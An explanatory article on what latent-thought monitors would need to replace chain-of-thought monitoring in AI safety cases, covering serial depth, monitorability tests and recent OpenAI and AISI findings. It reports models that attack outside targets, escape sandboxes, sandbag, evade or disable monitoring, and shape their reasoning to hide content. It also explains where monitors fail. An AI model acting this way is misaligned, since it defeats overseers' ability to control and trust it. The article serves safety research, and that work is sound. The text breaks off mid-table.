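# Requirements for latent-thought monitors to replace chain-of-thought monitoring in safety cases

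## Text reasoning, continuous thoughts and safety cases

Chain-of-thought monitoring supervises an AI model by reading its chain of thought (CoT), the text it writes to itself while working on a task. AI developers search this text for signs of misbehavior, and they cite the monitoring when they argue that a model is safe enough to use. The method assumes that the model reasons in words, but researchers have also built models that do part of their reasoning in vectors, long lists of numbers that people cannot read the way they read text. A developer that moved its main models to such a design would need a latent-thought monitor, an automated system that examines the vectors and flags suspected harmful intent. How well this monitor would have to work to replace CoT monitoring is an open question, and the answer depends partly on how language models compute.

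### How a model reasons in text

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer transforms every vector and mixes in information from earlier tokens. A latent state is the vector the model holds at one layer and one step. After the final layer, the model converts the last latent state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks a token. A forward pass is one trip through all the layers, and it produces one new token. Modern frontier models probably have around 100 layers, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten.

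A model can do an enormous amount of work in parallel in a single pass, but its number of layers limits it to a short sequence of steps that each depend on the last. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, connect this limit to a long-standing idea in complexity theory. Under widely believed conjectures, some problems that a computer can solve in reasonable time cannot be solved in a few sequential steps, however many processors work in parallel. One of these problems is a standard form of planning under uncertainty, so a model of limited depth should struggle to do much planning in a single pass.

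A model can get around this limit by writing out its intermediate steps. It appends each token it emits to its input and runs all its layers again, so a result from the top layer becomes available to the bottom layer. In a standard transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, this is the only route from later layers back to earlier ones. Long serial reasoning therefore has to pass through the text, so models have needed a scratchpad for hard tasks, and reading that scratchpad is useful for monitoring.

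A CoT monitor is usually a second language model that reads the first one's reasoning and judges whether it is misbehaving. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) argues for automating this work because a person cannot realistically check 10,000 lines of complex code. It also reports that models often state a plan to cheat outright, even writing "Let's hack". Chains of thought can also help investigators after an incident. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford told Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…*, that reading the chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could piece together what had happened. However, the chain of thought is an incomplete record of the computation, because a model can do some of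 its work inside its forward passes without writing it down.

### Continuous thoughts

The design that would take the text away goes back to Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. They named their method Coconut, for "chain of continuous thought". It changes one thing about the loop described above:

1. The model reads the question as usual, followed by a marker that switches it into latent mode.
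2. It runs a forward pass. At the top, where it would normally pick a word, it keeps the last latent state as a vector.
3. That vector goes in at the bottom as the next input, in the slot where a word's vector would have gone. It is now a continuous thought.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat a set number of times (six, for the arithmetic problems in the experiments).
5. A second marker switches the model back to language mode, and it writes its answer in words.

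Picking a word discards information that a continuous thought keeps. Hao and colleagues examined what the vectors held by forcing the model back into words after one or two thoughts and recording the probabilities. On one logic puzzle, the model gave its highest probability, 0.33, to one branch after the first thought, but after the second it gave 0.87 to a step on a different branch. The first vector had apparently kept several branches open, whereas a written chain would have had to name one and continue from it.

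Hao and colleagues start with a model trained on ordinary written reasoning, then replace the written steps with continuous thoughts in stages, beginning with the first step. They score the model only on the text that remains. They point out that this rewards whatever helps predict the remaining text and gives the model no reason to compress the deleted step into the vector. The vectors are therefore harder to interpret, because nothing in the training ties a continuous thought to the meaning of the step it replaced. Some of the content was still readable. When the researchers decoded the first continuous thought on an arithmetic problem, it often matched an intermediate value in the calculation.

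The results are mixed and come from GPT-2, a small, old model. On GSM8k, a set of grade-school math problems, Coconut scored 34.1%, compared with 42.9% for a written chain of thought and 16.5% for no reasoning. On a logic test built to require search, it scored 97.0%, compared with 77.5% for written reasoning. But a version with the same staged training and no continuous thoughts scored 95.5% on that test, so the continuous thoughts can explain only a little of the gain there. The math result is better evidence that they help, since the version without them scored only 21.6%.

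### Looping inside a step

Continuous thoughts are easy to confuse with recurrent depth, the design used in looped transformers. A looped model sends its latent states through some of the same layers several times before it emits a token. Astral Codex Ten gives an example with four layers in which the middle two run three times. The data pass through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4, for a total of eight layers of processing. The model then emits a token, which still goes onto the scratchpad.

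Looping is attractive because a model with 100 layers looped twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers while needing less memory, as Understanding AI's October 2026 article *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* explains. Press accounts have sometimes confused looped models with models that reason in continuous thoughts. Kahn described a looped transformer as producing no readable text except its final answer. That description fits a model that reasons wholly in continuous thoughts, but a looped model can still write out a full chain of thought while doing more computation between words.

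### Opaque serial depth

Both designs increase a model's opaque serial depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind define this as the length of the longest chain of computation a model can carry out without passing through something people can read.

Counting layers illustrates this. Three hypothetical models have four layers each, and each model uses 99 reasoning steps before giving a one-token answer, for a total of 100 forward passes per model. The looped model is the one from the example above.

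| Model | Layers run in total | Longest run of layers with no readable text |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, reasons in words | 400 | 4 |
| Looped, reasons in words | 800 | 8 |
| Reasons in continuous thoughts | 400 | 400 |

The plain model and the continuous-thought model do the same amount of computation, but the plain model produces readable text every four layers, while the continuous-thought model produces none until the answer. Looping multiplies the amount of computation between readable outputs by a small fixed number, whereas with continuous thoughts that amount grows for as long as the model reasons.

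"Layer" is a loose word, so the formal measure counts elementary operations on two numbers at a time. Adding up *n* numbers, for example, takes about log₂ *n* rounds of pairwise addition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out by hand that Google's Gemma 3 27B has an opaque serial depth of at most 11,662. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, adjusted the rules and give a rough formula for a standard transformer,

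depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d the length of the vectors and S the number of tokens in the context. A hypothetical model with 100 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a context of 131,072 tokens comes out at 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600. Doubling the context adds only 100 to that. Letting the same model take 1,000 steps in continuous thoughts multiplies it by 1,000, to 8.6 million. No open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000, Sheffield and colleagues found. They also note that writing text alongside the vectors would not bring the figure down, because the long path through the vectors would still be there.

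All these figures depend on what counts as readable, which is open to disagreement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat continuous thoughts as unreadable for the purpose of the calculation, but they offer two tests for deciding the matter. The first is whether somebody can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the vector or text alone. The second is what training shaped the vector or text to be. Text that began as an imitation of human writing, for example, probably still means roughly what it appears to mean. Sheffield and colleagues base their measure on a version of the second test, under which a continuous thought never qualifies, because no decoder can change the training that produced it. A latent-thought monitor therefore has to qualify under the first test, by answering questions about the model's reasoning correctly.

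Low depth also does not guarantee an informative chain of thought. If ordinary training turns a model's written reasoning into gibberish, the model's depth under Sheffield and colleagues' definition stays the same. They defined depth this way so that a developer can calculate it before training begins.

### Where frontier models stand

In early September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* set off a public argument over GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was about to release. An anonymous source had told the outlet that Astra uses recurrent depth. Critics feared this was a step toward "neuralese", a nickname for machine reasoning that people cannot follow. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", its 2023 model. Hashim (2026) noted in *What’s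 neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that Pachocki did not deny the use of recurrent depth. Kahn reported that OpenAI researchers said they had limited it to keep the reasoning legible.

A factor of two is less reassuring than it sounds. Open models had hardly become deeper since GPT-4, and Sheffield and colleagues think it plausible that OpenAI's models just before Astra were no deeper than GPT-4, or somewhat shallower. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. That is still a change of the size in the second row of the table, and far smaller than the one in the third.

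Astra also still reasons in text. According to Understanding AI, it can often answer easier problems directly but needs a written chain of thought for harder ones. However, OpenAI's tests found that chain harder to monitor than those of earlier models. Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, also reasons in text. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's safety report on the model, the GPT-6.2 system card, includes tests of how well it can evade CoT monitoring, which would make no sense for a model without a chain of thought. Looping has also spread to the Chinese company Z.ai, which released GLM-5.4 in November 2026 with a block of 28 layers that runs twice, according to kv.by's *Z.ai представила ИИ-модель GLM-5.4*. The article lists overlong reasoning and self-checking among the model's faults.

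So the full replacement of text by vectors is a question about possible later models. One obstacle is that models learn to reason in words partly by imitating the vast amount of written human reasoning, and nobody has a comparable stock of vectors to imitate. Coconut, for example, scored 14.4% on the math problems without the staged training on written reasoning, no better than a model that did not reason at all. But that was a small model in 2024, and the obstacle may not be permanent. Sheffield and colleagues are especially concerned about a scaled-up version of the full-bandwidth transformer, an August 2026 design that can pass unreadable state from token to token across its whole context.

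### Safety cases and the numbers behind a monitor

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The idea comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) divide a safety case into four parts: the objective, the argument that the system meets it, the evidence for the argument, and the scope within which these apply. Their example objective is to keep the yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people below one in ten million. The developer bears the burden of proof, and the system is considered unsafe until the argument is convincing. A safety case that relies on a monitor has to explain why the monitor, performing as well as the evidence shows it does, keeps the risk below the stated threshold.

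The example that Buhl and colleagues sketch relies little on monitoring because it rests on the claim that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. That claim is becoming difficult to defend. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, and a developer with a model that capable has to argue from its safeguards or from the model's good behavior. Monitoring can support either argument, and the monitor's accuracy then matters a great deal.

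Three numbers describe that, and an example shows how they are related. Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 trajectories, each the full record of one task, including every reasoning step and action. In 100 of them, the model actually had harmful intent.

| | Truly harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 999 out of 99,900, or 1%. The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful, here 100 out of 100,000, or 0.1%. Only about one in twelve of the monitor's flags points to real harm, despite its high recall and low false-positive rate, because harmless cases far outnumber harmful ones. Better engineering can improve the recall and the false-positive rate, but the base rate depends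 on the model and how people use it. A developer can only estimate the base rate, because an exact count would require a monitor that never missed.

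## What text chain-of-thought monitoring contributes now

A latent-thought monitor would have to supply whatever a safety case loses when there is no chain of thought to read. How much is lost depends on what a developer can claim from reading the chain of thought, and on how often monitors that read it are right.

### An argument in two parts

Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, splits the claim in two:

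1. The model cannot cause a catastrophe without using its chain of thought.
2. If the model does use its chain of thought to work toward a catastrophe, a monitor catches it.

The example is self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights (the numbers that make it up) to a computer outside its developer's control. The developer first tests whether the model can do this without writing anything down. If it can't, any successful attempt must involve written planning, and the developer then needs evidence that the monitor flags such planning. The argument covers only self-exfiltration, so any route to catastrophe that takes no written reasoning needs its own safety case.

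This argument can hold even if the chain of thought misrepresents the model's reasoning. Researchers have often found models omitting considerations that changed their answers or writing justifications after the fact, and Schulz accepts these findings. The text may include irrelevant reasoning, and the model may do plenty of silent thinking on harmless tasks, as long as it cannot think through the dangerous task without the monitor detecting it. The first part of the argument already allows for silent thinking, because the developer tests what the model can achieve when it does as much silent thinking as it can.

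The first part is hard to test. If testers block only the space set aside for reasoning, the model can work through the problem in its answer, and they will overestimate what it can do without writing out its reasoning. They can underestimate this ability if they test without meaningless filler tokens, which help some models by giving them extra positions for parallel computation. A model might also underperform on purpose. Underestimates are worse for a safety case because they make the model look safer than it is.

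A developer can use the two-part argument before release, when people try to provoke and detect bad tendencies, or during deployment, when an automated monitor has to stop bad actions as they happen. Deployment is the more demanding setting. According to Schulz, the argument fails there if any prompt would let the model get past the monitor, because a widely used model will probably encounter such a prompt eventually.

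### Having to think aloud and tending to

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives two reasons why a chain of thought might reveal misbehavior. The task may be too hard for the model to do without writing out its reasoning (necessity), or the model may tend to write its reasoning down even when it doesn't need to (propensity).

Schulz's first part is a claim about necessity. Propensity is also useful and may account for many of the blatant confessions that monitors have caught, though Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of monitoring's success so far comes from necessity and how much from propensity. But when monitoring relies on propensity alone, a clean record means little, because the model could have misbehaved without writing about it. Korbak and colleagues warn that monitoring in such cases "does not by itself produce strong evidence of safety".

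The necessity argument also has gaps. A model that has to write out some of its reasoning might write only the innocent-looking part. It is also unclear whether the worst harms require hard thinking. Korbak and colleagues expect that many do, especially those that require planning ahead and avoiding detection. They are less sure about agents that people routinely trust with high-stakes tasks, where a harmful action might take little thought.

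### Three kinds of test and one score

Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, built the test suite that OpenAI has used since December 2025. It measures monitorability, which is how reliably a monitor can tell what a model is doing from the signals available to it. The result always belongs to a pair, a model and a monitor, because a weak monitor can miss evidence that a stronger one would find. The suite has three kinds of test:

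- In an intervention test, the researchers change the input and measure how the answers shift. For example, they add a patient's own guess at the diagnosis to a medical case. The monitor has to recognize that the addition influenced the answer.
- In a process test, the model solves a math or physics problem that experts believe has only a few routes to a solution, each using known theorems. If the answer is right, the monitor has to find one of those routes in the reasoning.
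- In an outcome-property test, the researchers can establish something about the result independently. If a coding task is impossible and the model's code passes all the checks anyway, the model must have cheated, and the monitor has to say so.

They score the monitor with a number called g-mean²:

g-mean² = true-positive rate × true-negative rate

The true-positive rate is recall, and the true-negative rate is one minus the false-positive rate. The monitor in the earlier example, with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, scores 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.891. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0. A monitor that flags at random scores at most 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which it reaches by flagging with 50% probability.

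The more common F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, would be misleading here. On the 100,000 trajectories in that example, of which 0.1% were harmful, the monitor's F1 is about 0.15. If half the trajectories were harmful, the same monitor with the same error rates would have an F1 of 0.94. Models differ in how often they misbehave, so F1 would depend on both the model's rate of misbehavior and the monitor's accuracy.

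A developer making a safety case has to know both a monitor's recall and its false-positive rate, because different combinations of the two can give the same g-mean². A monitor with 99% recall and a 10% false-positive rate also scores 0.891, but on the same trajectories it would miss 1 harmful case instead of 10 and raise 9,990 false alarms instead of 999. Guan and colleagues did not tune their monitors to a fixed false-positive rate on ordinary traffic, so the scores don't show how those monitors would perform in deployment.

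Intervention tests need a more complicated version, because nobody can tell which individual answers the intervention caused. Suppose a model picks a certain answer 25% of the time by chance, and 85% when a hint points to it. The hint must account for at least 0.60 / 0.85, or 71%, of the hinted answers. Guan and colleagues give a monitor a recall score of 1 if it flags at least that share, and a proportionally lower score if it flags less. A monitor that flags 60% of the hinted answers gets 0.60 / 0.71, or 0.85. They multiply the recall score by the square root of the product of two true-negative rates, one from runs with the hint and one from runs without. If those rates are 0.81 and 1.00, the final score is 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.765.

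This version is lenient. If the model in the example followed the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guessed, the hint caused 94% of the hinted answers. A monitor that flagged 71% of them would get a perfect recall score while missing at least a quarter of the cases in which the hint mattered.

### Reading thoughts compared with reading actions

Guan and colleagues tested GPT-5 Thinking as a monitor with access to only a model's chain of thought, only its actions and final answer, or everything. The monitor did much better with only the chain of thought than with only the actions and final answer, and it generally did best with everything. Longer chains of thought were usually easier to monitor. Scores were low with actions alone or with very short chains of thought.

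Recall was high in all but one of the outcome-property tests. In that test, the model lacked a tool or information it needed to finish its task, and the misbehavior was pretending otherwise. Such a lie requires no reasoning, so the lower recall fits the distinction between necessity and propensity. In the other outcome-property tests, the few misses the researchers found seemed to come from wrong labels.

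They suggest the action-only score as a baseline for the monitoring performance that would remain if models stopped producing readable reasoning. By that measure, a latent-thought monitor has to make up the difference in score between a monitor that sees only actions and one that sees everything.

All their monitors were OpenAI models, which may have been better at reading other OpenAI models than at reading anyone else's. A later result suggests that using a monitor from the same model family can also hurt. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulated security test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, used GPT-6.2 Astra to check records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of them when given only the actions, and 51% when also given the full chain of thought. OpenAI published neither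 the number of records nor an explanation, so this is weak evidence about monitoring in general. But AISI warns that models from the same family may share blind spots, and the result is still a counterexample to the assumption that adding the text can only help.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, offers a measure that is easier to run. A language model rates whether a person could follow a chain of thought and whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. The frontier models of the time did well on both. The ratings measure how readable a model's reasoning is by default, and the researchers intend them to supplement, not replace, tests against deliberately evasive models.

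### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

Nine months after OpenAI introduced its suite, its new model did worse on it. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, using the same three views:

| Monitor | What it sees besides the inputs | Astra's score compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
|---|---|---|
| CoT-only | The chain of thought | Lower at most lengths, but closer when the text is long |
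| Action-only | Tool calls, their results and the outputs | Higher |
| Full-context | The chain of thought, tool calls and outputs | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the decline comes from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought are shorter, are more often empty or nearly empty, and often leave out or soften the evidence a monitor needs. The gap largely closed in three of the test environments once OpenAI compared chains of similar, longer length, but it did not in two others. One of those two was the medical test described above, where the patient's guess shifted Astra's diagnoses but Astra wrote what looked like an independent justification.

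The action-only monitor's improvement is only partly real. In two environments, Astra's final answers acknowledged the influence more openly. In others, the difference came from mistakes the monitor had made about GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap between the action-only monitor and the full-context monitor has therefore narrowed mostly for a bad reason. A latent-thought monitor that matched what chain-of-thought text adds for Astra would meet a lower standard than one that matched what it adds for GPT-5.6 Sol.

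Recall also varied widely with the kind of misbehavior. OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy planted in a security exercise. When the instructions did not mention monitoring, the CoT-only and full-context monitors both caught every successful attack. But the first layer of OpenAI's production monitor caught almost none of either model's sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests) on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. On coding tasks, it caught less than half of Astra's sandbagging when the instructions did not mention monitoring.

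OpenAI's explanation is that many highly destructive actions are incriminating by themselves, whereas a wrong answer looks the same whether or not the model was trying. When the action doesn't reveal intent, the evidence for it has to come from elsewhere. Even a latent-thought monitor that matched today's production system would be inadequate for a safety case that depends on catching sandbagging.

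In tests that set models a forbidden task, OpenAI and AISI have both found that recent models escape detection more often than earlier ones. The evidence that hard tasks require a chain of thought has held up better. OpenAI had Astra try to solve math problems covertly while it worked on software. These problems normally take Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens, most of them reasoning it can't do silently. A full-context monitor looking for irrelevant math caught it every time. OpenAI concludes that the danger may be largely confined to misbehavior that Astra can carry out without a chain of thought. It is therefore very important how much misbehavior falls into that category.

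### How much Astra can do silently

AISI has used competition mathematics to estimate how well models reason without a chain of thought. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a strong contestant needs for problems that the model solves half the time. Astra's horizon was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which may have inflated the estimate. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (December 2026) reported newer AISI figures of about 40 minutes for Astra and at most about 6 for any model tested before it. In both comparisons, Astra's horizon is roughly seven to nine times as long.

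These figures are for half-hour math problems, and they don't show that Astra could carry out a cyberattack or an escape without a chain of thought. They do make Schulz's first part harder to defend. A developer who established in early 2026 that a model was harmless without its chain of thought could not assume the same of its successor. OpenAI has no plans to let customers switch off Astra's reasoning, but that is only a partial remedy because Astra often leaves its chain of thought nearly empty anyway. A full-context monitor then has little more information than an action monitor.

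### Control over the text

Researchers also measure CoT controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about its own chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words or writing only in lowercase. Low scores are reassuring because a model that can't shape its reasoning text when asked probably can't shape it to mislead a monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that reasoning models still struggled with this. The Decoder gave scores of 0.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 0.1% for DeepSeek R1.

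Astra follows instructions to control its chain of thought much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 Thinking. Long chains of thought are harder to control, so OpenAI compared chains of similar length. Among those between 750 and 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. AISI's own test gave 93% for Astra and 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rates differ because the tests do, but Astra scored higher in both.

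How much controllability matters for monitoring is less clear. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) ranks 12 models by controllability and by their scores on six of OpenAI's monitorability tests. The relationship between the two rankings depends on the test and on the instruction the models had to follow. Controllability is therefore best treated as a warning sign, not a substitute for measured recall.

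OpenAI does not fully know why Astra changed. Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good results, which had not happened with earlier models. In September, OpenAI was fairly confident that it had not significantly rewarded or penalized the content of the chain of thought directly. It was also quite confident that changes to the architecture, which matter because of the dispute over Astra's looped layers, had not caused the rise in controllability. However, OpenAI found that silent ability rose together with controllability, and it did not rule out architecture as a cause of silent ability. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed the study of what affects monitorability among OpenAI's continuing work.

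The trend extends beyond one company's tests. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in AISI's pre-release tests of frontier models, many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. According to 凤凰网, recent models are better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, though they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only by explicitly instructing models to do it, and has no figures for how often it happens in ordinary use. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

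Even reasoning that a model writes out can be hard to use. AISI found Astra's reasoning generally understandable but compressed, with more unclear phrases than before. Outside testers may also get only summaries of the reasoning, and on long simulated cyberattacks up to 80% of the summaries were missing.

### What else the text is for

OpenAI now requires safety cases internally, and it monitors all tool-using training and evaluation of its frontier models. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a layered system. Probes first score the model's latent states. Reviewer models then read the reasoning and tool calls, and investigative agents can go through the whole transcript before deciding whether to call a person. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident through this system, it raised an alert about 30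 minutes after the models left their sandbox (the isolated environment meant to contain them), more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is a large practical benefit of the whole system, but OpenAI has not published how the replay would have gone without the chain of thought. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models.

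Developers use the chain of thought for more than live alarms, so a replacement that raised alarms well might still lose the other uses. During training, the text helps them notice reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. It can show that an evaluation is broken, for instance because a tool failed or the model remembered the answer. Korbak and colleagues add that it can reveal a model's goals before the model acts on them. It also helps investigators after an incident, as it did in the Hugging Face case.

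The text can also show whether a model broke a rule by mistake or by choice. AISI put Astra in simulated security exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In a subset of runs likely to tempt it out of bounds, Astra always considered in its reasoning what the exercise allowed, and it often attacked outside targets anyway. An action log would record the same attacks without showing that Astra had thought about the limits. Astra also frequently considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI could not tell how far that had influenced it.

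Chain-of-thought monitoring can also reveal when a model suspects it is being tested, which matters because such a model may behave better than it otherwise would. In a simulation of its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI found signs of this awareness in 9.6% of Astra's trajectories and 2.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Exame reports a November study in which OpenAI looked for the same awareness in six models. Depending on the model, they wrote that they suspected a test in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one particular test, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of episodes from real Codex use. These figures include only suspicions that the models wrote down, so they would miss any left unstated.

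The same weakness affects OpenAI's evidence that Astra is better behaved than its predecessor. In that simulation of 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. OpenAI identified misbehavior by judging the chain of thought, and Astra's chains of thought have become less informative, so some of the drop could come from Astra writing less rather than behaving better. Tests that count what a model does are a useful check. In one, after a reviewer refused to let the model run a command, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, and Astra never did.

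## What the safety argument needs when the thoughts are vectors

Schulz's two-part argument starts with what a model can do without writing its reasoning down, because a CoT monitor can't catch unwritten reasoning. A model that reasons in continuous thoughts writes none of its reasoning as text. But the developer runs the model on its own computers and can record all of the reasoning by saving every vector. The doubtful premise is now that the monitor can interpret the saved vectors.

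### Access and understanding

Complete access to a model's latent states requires little storage. In a model with 100 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers, at two bytes per number, 1,000 continuous thoughts take up about 16 megabytes. The latent states at all 100 layers would take up about 1.6 gigabytes per task, but the developer doesn't have to keep them. The developer can recompute them later from the weights, the text and the continuous thoughts, apart from small rounding differences.

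Interpretations of latent thoughts are harder to verify than interpretations of written ones. Hao and colleagues could check their decoding of a continuous thought on an arithmetic problem because they knew the intermediate values. There is no known correct answer to check against when a monitor judges whether a model intends to steal its own weights. Anyone who doubts a CoT monitor's verdict can at least read the passage in question, but they can't do the same with a list of 8,192 numbers.

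Even when reasoning is written as text, a monitor can have access to it without understanding it. Sheffield and colleagues worded their definition of readable reasoning to exclude one loophole, in which a developer encodes the vectors a model reasons in as ordinary words. The model would appear to reason in language, but a monitor could learn nothing from reading the words.

Schulz's argument covers designs like Coconut as long as somebody can translate their thoughts into something a monitor can use. If only another AI system can interpret the vectors, and people cannot check its readings, the developer is making what Schulz describes as a deference case, in which an AI system the developer trusts vouches for the model. He considers this the hardest kind of safety case to make. Other kinds argue from a model's inability, its safeguards or its good behavior. For a deference case, the developer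 needs separate arguments that the AI reader is competent and honest.

### Six claims

The rebuilt argument concludes that monitoring will stop the model from deliberately causing a catastrophe in this deployment. It depends on six claims, all of which must be true.

| Claim | Evidence for it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage: the monitor sees every state that matters | A list of everything the model runs, checked against the monitor's logs | A copy of the model, or an agent it launches, running without a monitor |
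| Relevance: the property the monitor reads drives the behavior | Changing that property inside the model changes what the model does | The model misbehaves just as often after testers remove the property |
| Recall: the monitor flags enough harmful cases | Results on realistic cases where testers know the truth | A kind of harm that the monitor mostly misses |
| Workload: its alarms are few enough to act on | The alarm rate on ordinary traffic, compared with what reviewers can handle | A backlog, or reviewers who dismiss alarms out of habit |
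| Response: a response arrives before harm | Timed drills and replays of real incidents | Harm that happens faster than the response |
| Persistence: all this still holds for the deployed version | Repeat tests on the exact version in use | Further training, or a new model, without new tests |

The conclusion is less certain than the separate claims. A reviewer who was 95% sure of each of the six claims, with independent doubts about each, would be only 74% sure that all six were true.

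Coverage is mostly bookkeeping, but developers still get it wrong. OpenAI has found several cases where it monitored an agent but not a deployment the agent had launched, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026). Under rules that OpenAI is planning, each type of workload would need its own safety case for monitoring, and an automatic system would shut down those that don't meet the requirements. That remedy should work equally well whether the agent's thoughts are text or vectors.

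The relevance claim changes most. In the text argument, a hard task forces the model to put its reasoning where the monitor can read it. A continuous-thought model also has to send its reasoning through its latent states, but the monitor reads only some property of those states, and the harmful behavior may not depend on that property. For example, a monitor developed on simulated cyberattacks might respond to the subject of network security rather than to attacks, in which case it would flag a defender's routine work and miss sabotage in an accounting task. The model may even hardly need the vectors the monitor reads, as might have been the case on Coconut's logic test.

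OpenAI's layered system has a sensible way to look for cases that its probes miss. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that a random 5% of the activity that the probes clear still goes to further review. If that review found 3 harmful cases, the developer could estimate that the probes had missed about 60 in total. Without a written chain of thought, however, the reviewer model would have only the actions to examine, so it would find only the misses that show up there.

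False alarms from the probes are also tolerable because the reviewer sorts them out. Frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer. So the current system uses latent states to select cases for review, and the reviewer relies on text. A latent-thought monitor would have to both select and review cases, or send many more of them to people. Human reviewers can handle few cases. At Anthropic, they got through roughly thirty monitoring summaries a week, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* (2026), which covers an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI.

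The evidence on response times is better. In September 2026, a model in training reached the live internet through a misconfiguration. OpenAI's system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, Business Today reports. The company's stated targets are slower. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, and it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't rule out a false positive within 30 minutes, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI is also moving toward checks at least every 30 minutes. If a harmful act came just after a check, these limits would allow about 90 minutes before a pause. That would have been easily fast enough in the Hugging Face incident, but it is far too slow to stop a single command that deletes a database.

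A latent-thought monitor could in principle respond faster by scoring each state as the model computes it and holding back a tool call until the score is available. OpenAI's classifiers already inspect activity at every sampled token. But the developer would have to trust the score enough to interrupt work automatically, which is practical only if false alarms are rare.

Persistence is probably harder to achieve with vectors than with text. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers found that when a developer swaps in a new model, the monitor keeps evaluating it against the old one until someone updates the rules. A CoT monitor can at least read the new model's English, but developers may have to rebuild a latent-thought monitor because training can change what the vectors represent.

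Outside assessors are already working with a similar list of claims. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations, including the safety lab Apollo Research. Apollo will examine whether training rewarded subversion, whether tests can elicit it, whether models have attempted it in internal use, and whether the "reasoning behind subversion would be detectable", according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A finding of no attempts is worth little unless that reasoning would be detectable. Showing this for a continuous-thought model would require evidence for both relevance and recall. Apollo's four claims do not cover whether anyone would respond in time.

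### What the monitor adds

A developer that gives up text will still have an action monitor, so the recall of the latent-thought monitor by itself is a poor guide to its value. The useful number is its marginal contribution:

marginal contribution = recall with actions and latent states − recall with actions alone

Suppose the action monitor and the latent-thought monitor each catch 70 of 100 harmful cases. The developer investigates any case that either monitor flags.

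| Which cases the latent-thought monitor catches | Caught by at least one monitor | Marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|
| The same 70 as the action monitor | 70 | 0 points |
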